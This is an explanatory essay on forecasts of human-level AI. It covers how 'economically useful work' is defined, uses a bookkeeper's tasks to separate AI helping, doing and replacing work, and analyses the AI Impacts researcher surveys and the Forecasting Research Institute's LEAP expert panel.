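# Forecasts of when AI will match humans at economically useful tasks, and how much is already covered

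## What it means to match humans at economically useful tasks

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when AI systems will do economically useful work as well as people do. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies all make them. Their predicted dates have moved from around mid-century toward the near term over the past five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. Other researchers test AI systems directly by giving them real work, such as writing a legal brief, and comparing the results with what paid professionals produced.

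People disagree about when AI will match humans at economically useful work, and about whether this has already partly happened. The second question became hard to avoid in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called Astra and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or was close. Some older definitions of AGI would put its arrival several years ago, as Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), but by other definitions the systems still lack essential abilities.

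Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, but Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. The differences in meaning are easier to clear up, starting with what counts as a piece of work.

### Tasks and occupations

Economists who study technology and jobs usually treat an occupation, such as bookkeeper or lawyer, as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work with an identifiable result, such as a reconciled bank statement or a drafted contract clause. Skills are different from tasks. An AI system that passes an accountancy exam has shown some skill, but not necessarily that it can do a task such as closing a company's books at the end of the month.

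Splitting jobs into tasks lets economists describe a machine that takes over part of a job. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, distinguishes four things a new technology can do. It can make workers more productive at tasks they already do, make machines better at tasks machines already do, move a task from people to machines, or create tasks that nobody did before. Each affects wages and the demand for workers differently. Only moving tasks from people to machines is automation, but a prediction that AI will "transform" bookkeeping could mean any of the four.

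The usual list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations in it, 2,087 "detailed work activities" and 18,796 tasks. Each task belongs to a single occupation, while a detailed work activity, such as "Calculate financial data", is broader and can appear in several occupations.

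Bookkeepers are a good example, partly because there were about 1.6 million of them in 2024, with a median wage of $50,670 a year. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for the occupation, 13 "core" and 15 "supplemental", and rates each for importance. Operating computers with accounting software has the highest rating at 94, checking figures and postings for accuracy has 92, and maintaining inventory records has the lowest at 64. Preparing payroll is labeled supplemental despite its rating of 93, so the labels don't depend on importance alone.

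This list was not written for scoring machines, which affects any claim that AI can do some percentage of it. "Comply with federal, state, and company policies" is a condition on all the other work and has no separate result. Reconciling records appears in two entries, so a system that learns to do it gets credit for it twice. Another entry combines filing, answering telephones and routine letters, and a system might manage one of those and fail at another. Bookkeepers' jobs also vary. When asked how automated their job was, 21% answered "highly" and 35% answered "not at all", but the database has a single occupation entry for all of them.

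The list also goes out of date. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes an August 2026 release with new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations for which the database holds data from people in the job or occupational experts. A percentage of O\*NET tasks is a share of the entries in this list, which may be a fair guide to the share of the work but is not the same thing.

### The choices inside a "human-level" claim

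Many discussions of AGI start from the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI now gives AGI less prominence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, as increasingly about the present. The 2018 definition is still useful to examine because readers must decide for themselves what almost every word in it means.

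Sarma and colleagues collect definitions that compare AI with a typical human, a well-educated adult, or the best human professionals in each field. These standards differ widely. A typical adult cannot run a payroll, so beating that person at payroll is easy. Beating the median working bookkeeper is harder, and beating one at the 90th percentile is harder still. A system that equals the best specialist in every field would be doing something no human has ever done. Even a single label can refer to different standards. The RAND report describes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, once as machines outperforming humans at every task and once as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human.

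"Outperform" needs a quality bar, and the right bar depends on the work. Among bookkeepers, 81% say that being exact is extremely important in their job. An AI system that enters 300 invoices a month and gets 95% of them right might score well on a test, but it leaves 15 wrong entries, and someone has to check all 300 to find them. An advertising copywriter's client may be happy with a tool that produces one unusable draft in twenty. A claim that AI does "human-quality" work might mean that its output is better on average, that graders prefer it in a blind comparison, or that it goes wrong no more often than a person does, and a system can meet one of these standards while failing the others.

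Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI's wording does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. The obvious reading is more than half, but analysts can count tasks, or weight them by the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn for them, and the answers differ. Survey researchers avoid "most" by asking when every occupation will be fully automatable, a far more demanding standard called full automation of labour (FAOL). The range of tasks a system can do is also separate from how well it does them. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (the technology behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

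Whether "work" includes physical work changes the claim more than small differences in percentages do. Some definitions deliberately cover only cognitive work that a person could do remotely. That is reasonable to forecast, but it excludes cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, as well as some of what office workers do. For example, O\*NET lists receiving and banking cash as a core bookkeeping task. Wan and colleagues examined why a chatbot would save workers little time on many tasks, and found that the most common reason was the need for physical interaction.

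OpenAI's definition leaves out cost, while HLMI, as the surveys define it, requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than human workers. At the median bookkeeper's wage of $24.36 an hour, eight hours of bank reconciliation costs about $195. If a system did the job equally well for $400, it would match the bookkeeper in quality, but no employer would buy it. The same system could save money in a country where wages are three times as high.

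The last choice is how much human help the system may have, which OpenAI addresses with the phrase "highly autonomous". People may pick the task, gather the documents, check the output and answer for the mistakes. A scoring guide that Wan and colleagues reproduce from earlier research makes a distinction that is missing from many public claims. In one grade, the system does 80–100% of the work at high quality, but a person must oversee it because of liability, customers' trust or rare disastrous failures. In a higher grade, the system does all the work, nobody routinely checks it, and people are not liable for its errors.

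With the loose choices, OpenAI's definition means roughly that AI, with a person checking its work, beats the median worker on just over half of the tasks people do at a computer, regardless of cost. With the strict choices, AI has to beat the best practitioners, unaided and for less money, at work that earns most of the economy's wages, including construction and nursing. Someone could reasonably think that AI already meets the loose version but is decades from meeting the strict one.

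### Helping, doing, using and replacing

Even with those choices made, people easily confuse four different claims about AI and a job: that AI can help with a task, that AI can do the task, that people use AI for the task, and that the job no longer needs a person. A hypothetical bookkeeper at a small chain of shops, who works 40 hours a week and has only five tasks, shows how these claims differ.

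| Task | Hours a week | Can AI help? | Can AI do it? | Does the firm use AI for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter suppliers' invoices | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconcile the bank statement | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prepare payroll | 6 | Yes | No, it makes too many errors | Yes, and she checks every line |
| Phone customers who pay late | 8 | Yes, it drafts what to say | No | No |
| Collect the shops' cash and bank it | 4 | No | No | No |

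AI can help with four of her five tasks. Researchers call this exposure, and most later work builds on the measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People and the model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would substantially cut the time a worker needs to do a task at the same quality. They judged that it would for about 15% of US tasks with the model alone, and for 47% to 56% with software built on top of the model. The measure deliberately doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

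Estimates also depend heavily on how the judges imagine AI being used. Under the older scoring method, AI could save restaurant hosts 80–100% of the time they spend taking and recording reservations. Wan and colleagues had a language model play the host and go through the work step by step, and got 0–25%, because a chatbot with no link to the restaurant's systems can't do much about a waiting list. By their method, at least half of the tasks are exposed in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% by the older one. Their estimate covers only chatbots, not agents, which are AI systems that operate software themselves.

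Saying that a system can do a task is a stronger claim. It means that the system completes the work to the standard the employer would require of a person, and nobody has to redo it. We call such a task covered, and coverage is the share of a stated set of tasks that is covered. AI covers two of the bookkeeper's five tasks, or 40%, but those two take 22 of her 40 hours, or 55%. Both figures are correct, so whether AI can do most of her job depends on whether we count tasks or hours.

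People don't use AI for every task it can do, and they use it for some tasks it can't do alone. The firm's system could reconcile the bank statement, but the owner will not give it access to the account. The firm does let AI draft the payroll, which it cannot get right unaided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with its own records of what people use Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use came to 33%. The researchers had never seen Claude authorise drug refills for pharmacies, though a model could plausibly speed up that task. Anthropic calls the 33% "coverage", but it measures use, and it gives tasks that people do together with Claude half the weight of tasks they hand over completely. It also leaves out use of other companies'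 models, so actual use is probably higher.

The firm still needs its bookkeeper to phone customers, carry cash and check the payroll. But suppose it employs two bookkeepers with the same weekly workload, and AI takes over invoice entry and drafts the payroll, halving the time they spend on it. Each then has 23 hours of work left, 46 between them, so the firm still needs both. If the owner relents about the bank account, the total falls to 30 hours, which one person can handle. A job can therefore disappear even when AI fully does only two of its five tasks. The owner could also keep both bookkeepers and give them new work, such as finding out which shops lose money.

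Economists disagree about how much of a job AI must affect before employment changes. Anthropic cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's tasks depend on one another so closely that effects might appear only once AI has some role in all of them. Anthropic's own comparison found no clear rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI by its measure, relative to workers with no exposure. The data could have revealed a difference of about one percentage point. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into the exposed occupations slowed by about 14%, a result that is barely statistically significant.

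Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may not repeat. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

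## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The best-known forecasts of HLMI and FAOL come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The largest survey ran in October 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Taken together, the 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to outdo people at every task by 2047 (HLMI), and a 50% chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2116 (FAOL). The second date is 69 years later, although a machine that could do every task would seem able to do every job.

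### Who answered, and how their answers became one date

Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, then decided to pay everyone after comparing the two response rates.

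Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, typically including either the one on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the one on full automation of labor (FAOL), but not both. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions came with instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

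Both definitions cover physical work as well as computer work. Neither specifies which human worker the machine has to beat, so one respondent could have had the median bookkeeper in mind and another the best one in the country.

No respondent had to name a single date. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, starting at zero in the present and rising toward certainty in the far future. They then averaged all the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to HLMI being feasible by year $t$, the combined forecast from $n$ people is

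$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, another gives it 50% and a third 10%, the average is 50%, but only one of the three thinks 2047 is an even bet. The real answers were about that far apart. Adamczewski reanalysed the raw data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and found that, among respondents who gave years, the middle 70% put even odds of HLMI from 7 to 50 years away. The narrow band around the average in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured that average, not how closely respondents agreed.

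Adamczewski also criticised the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers and missed the third. But when he used curves that match all three, the combined forecast hardly changed.

### The dates since 2016

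Assuming that science continues without major disruption, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in every round.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
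| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years |

The first round had 352 respondents, 21% of the authors contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The HLMI date moved by one year between that round and the 2022 survey. It then moved by 13 years in the 14 months before October 2023, during which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two conferences to six venues, but that probably doesn't explain the change. In 2023, people who had published at the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of everyone else's.

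The FAOL date is much less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 97 people answered the question in the first round and 202 in the second. Forecasts for particular tasks moved far less than either date. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them.

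AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses. About 10% of people responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. The forecast dates for both milestones moved earlier again, HLMI by five years and FAOL by 18. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

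These dates therefore record what researchers believed at the time. The 2023 respondents answered before AI agents could do much useful work, and many of them would presumably answer differently now. A small October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews gives some idea of how differently. It asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. That definition leaves out physical work and cost, so even a much larger poll using it would not be comparable with the survey's 2047 date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI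 would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which is a still narrower milestone.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked about timing in two ways. It gave half the respondents probabilities, such as 50%, and asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be that likely. It gave the other half periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked how likely HLMI was within each. Someone with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive should give the same forecast either way.

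People who supplied years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it affects the smaller questions too. Adamczewski gives the example of retail sales, where the median respondent saw a 50% chance that machines could do the whole job by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

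It isn't clear why this happens. Offering people a horizon of 40 or 50 years may make a long wait seem normal, or people may be reluctant to give a high probability to anything so dramatic. The question format has nothing to do with AI, yet it moves the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It doesn't explain that change, because both surveys mixed the two formats in the same way. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 or 38 years.

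### Why would jobs take 69 years longer than tasks?

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. A list of a bookkeeper's tasks may leave out noticing which one needs doing first, but that is also part of her work, and HLMI is supposed to include everything.

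The gap between HLMI and FAOL already appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski published, so the averaging didn't create it. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. The gap is large with both ways of asking, even though their results differ in many other respects.

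The curves do make the exact FAOL date doubtful, though. People who supplied probabilities did so for years no later than 2073, so the forecast extrapolates their views beyond that. Adamczewski also found that respondents were split for 2080 and 2100, with one large group having FAOL probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The average of these two groups crosses 50% around 2116, but few people need to have believed in that date. The same method gives an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843.

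Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because anything feasible by 2033 is also feasible by 2043. But those were only about 3% of the answers to the timing questions. Careless answers should also err in both directions, and the gap ran the same way in four separate rounds. Individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves either, because each was randomly assigned one of the two questions. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views.

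Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a war or a collapse might have given later dates for FAOL. A former AI Impacts employee doubts this in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, since most respondents probably didn't read that closely. A disruption would also have to be enormous to delay AI by decades; COVID, for example, did not.

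Some people may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and the instruction to think about feasibility is easy to forget. Sarma and colleagues, who are researchers at RAND, made this mistake when they described FAOL as requiring economic deployment, so respondents hurrying through a 16-minute survey could have made it too. But this can hardly explain the whole gap unless respondents also expected employers to keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines became better and cheaper at everything.

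The survey contains some evidence that respondents didn't put FAOL in the next century mainly because they thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mental. Before the FAOL question, they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts with 39. Building trades and repair work were not in the top five. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's job before an AI researcher's, and to wire a house before they could write a publishable machine-learning paper.

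The most promising explanations seem to me to be the order of the questions and a narrow reading of the word "task". People in the FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) would be automated, and then did the same for the occupation they thought would be last. They had therefore just been thinking about the job they considered hardest to automate when they reached the main question. People in the HLMI group had often just been thinking about things like folding laundry or writing a school essay, and could easily have taken "every task" to mean everything of roughly that kind. The former employee's best guess is also that the answer depends on what people imagine a task to be, perhaps something small and well specified that leaves out the vaguer responsibilities of a job.

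An earlier survey suggests how much the last few tasks can matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do given shares of all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could do 99% within 50 years. By that forecast, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. If the HLMI group was picturing most tasks and the FAOL group was picturing the very last job, their forecasts would differ by a few decades without either group being confused, but this would not account for the full 69-year gap.

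Someone could test this fairly easily by checking whether people who saw hard tasks before the HLMI question gave later HLMI dates. The tasks were assigned at random, and the anonymised data are public. Asking the same people both questions would be an even better test.

Until then, neither date should be called *the* researchers' forecast of human-level AI, though 2047 usually is. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cite the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He pooled the two sets of answers and got a 50% date of 2073, but this averages two groups who may have been answering different questions.

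Answers to a third question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level ability during their time in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is a rough check at best, because areas such as "speech recognition" together don't cover everything people do at work.

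### Some of the dated milestones, three years later

The survey also included 39 narrower tasks, which are easier to check. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year of choosing to. For 33 of the 39, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

Two of the earliest dates were for writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector, and for translating about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no training as a translator. AI does both in late 2026, but this is weak evidence of the researchers' foresight, because AI could arguably do both when they answered, seven months after GPT-4 became available. AI Impacts kept every task from its 2016 list for comparison, whether or not a machine could already do it, and a forecast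 curve that starts at zero in 2023 can't represent the opinion that AI can already do a task.

Building a payment site is a better test. The system gets specifications and has to produce the whole website, including secure payments, without further human input. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of being possible by 2028. Coding agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A basic shop that takes cards through an existing payment company is a job of that size, so the forecast was right, if slightly cautious.

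The survey listed truck driving and retail sales as whole occupations, so machines have to do all of the work better and for less money than people. The combined forecasts put both in the 2030s. In 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. That covers part of a trucker's job, but drivers also reverse into cramped loading bays, secure loads and deal with breakdowns. In retail, AI can answer a customer's questions and place an order, but someone still has to fetch another size from the stockroom, and replacing that person takes a robot that is both capable and cheap. The 2022 and 2023 respondents gave later dates for both occupations than the 2016 respondents had, while the date for HLMI moved earlier.

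These examples are too few to assess the accuracy of the whole survey. In them, the researchers were, if anything, a little too cautious about computer work. The forecasts for the two physical jobs can't be judged yet.

### Selection and forecasting skill

With a response rate of 15%, the researchers who answered could easily differ from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. Few people left after seeing the questions, as 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

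Her team also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This matters for the forecast dates because researchers at the companies building the most capable systems see those systems first, and the heads of these companies tend to give much earlier dates. The problem is probably getting worse. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks that researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because their employers publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Both gaps suggest that a more representative sample would have given an earlier date, though the second effect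 is small.

Much of Grace's defence concerns a different criticism, that people worried about human extinction flocked to the survey. She answers it well, since only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. That is less reassuring for the dates, because it means most of the people behind the 2047 figure had not studied the question closely.

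The respondents are also experts in AI, not in forecasting, and people who know a subject well often predict it badly. Grace and colleagues concede this but reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, as when a crowd estimates the weight of an ox. Averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones, and the effects of question wording show that the shared errors here are large. Grace lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's serious weaknesses. She argues that the guesses are still worth having because governments act on some view of the future whether or not they ask researchers, and she recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

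More recent evidence suggests that experts tend to underestimate AI progress, at least over short periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one calendar quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

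## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

That 14% forecast came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. This is a weaker forecast than "AGI by 2050" because it is conditional. The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, which is not quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist.

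### Who is on the panel

LEAP's organisers wanted experts whom a government would be likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts invited people who had published at certain conferences (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). At least one of LEAP's first three surveys was answered by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

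LEAP has a self-selection problem similar to that of the AI Impacts survey. The organisers listed 4,013 candidates, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other experts came from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, or were recommended by someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of the respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of the respondents, against 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, so that each laboratory employee counts for about two people. The main results hardly changed, but weighting only works if the employees who joined think like those who didn't.

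LEAP has found little sign that company researchers give earlier dates than other experts. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. This is some evidence that recruiting more people from industry would not change the forecasts much, but it isn't strong, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

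Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and spend a median of 44 minutes on each one. Superforecasters earn half as much and spend 90 minutes.

A panel's main advantage is that it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. When AI Impacts' forecast date moved by 13 years between two surveys, some of the movement could have come from different people answering. Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same experts the same questions repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. LEAP repeated a question for the first time in April 2026, nine months after first asking it. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'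 from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

### Questions that someone can check

For most LEAP questions, the organisers state in advance what would settle the answer. For example, they asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024, though a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. This share measures how much people use AI for help, so a high figure wouldn't show that AI could do the work alone. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

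Checkable questions also let the organisers pay prizes for accuracy. They use what statisticians call proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. If a panelist reports probability $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the probability is $q$ therefore expects a penalty of

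$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A panelist who believes 30% but reports 50%, perhaps to sound less sceptical, raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

Murphy and colleagues also want to find out whether the people who do best on short-term questions have different long-term views from the rest. If they do, policymakers could give their long-term forecasts more weight. Nobody yet knows whether skill at predicting next year's test scores carries over to predictions for 2050.

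In the ninth wave of the survey, held in the early summer of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. A question this precise can exclude events that a reader interested in government intervention would probably count.

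### Forecasting what the panel will say

In the first wave, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. No statistic could settle which description came closest, and people may still disagree about it in 2030, so nobody could score a direct forecast. The organisers instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description then. For rapid progress, the experts' average answer was 23%.

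The first version of the white paper presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal then analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The organisers had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but a footnote described the answer as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text treated it as a third quantity, the probability that progress would actually be rapid.

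titotal gives an example. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will announce rapid progress is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

or 36%, although her own belief is 23%.

A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is even harder to interpret. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP penalised squared errors on this question, so her best answer is the weighted average, 36%. If LEAP had penalised the size of the error instead of its square, her best answer would have been 20%. Under the squared-error rule, a panelist with the same expectations of her colleagues who answered 23%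 would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Few panelists probably worked any of this out. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Since nobody knows how each panelist interpreted the question, the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

The institute corrected the wording in both the paper and the launch post, which now give 23% as the expected share of panelists. Ezra Karger, the paper's corresponding author, defended the format with the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he might still predict his colleagues' opinions well, and the organisers can reward him for that. titotal replied that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI progress from their view of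 the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress even odds and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

titotal's remedy is to ask people what they believe, and then ask a second question about the panel that the organisers can score. This seems clearly better, and it would add little to a survey that already takes 44 minutes. Karger also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence each, and titotal agreed that a fault in one of 18 questions doesn't invalidate the rest.

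### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the person performs. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
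2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The first condition is demanding mainly because of the word "every". A system that beat nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers, but could do only 80% of a diplomat's tasks, would not qualify. The cost condition is loose enough that a system could still count as AGI if it cost $970 to do a bank reconciliation that a bookkeeper does for $195. The definition doesn't say how much a person may supervise or check the work. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as AI beating the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

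Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this will happen. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

These dates apply only if the panel agrees this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. News reports could easily omit that condition and say "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the 80% chance that the panel does agree by the probability given for a particular date gives a rough overall forecast for that date.

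| Year | Experts' chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people.

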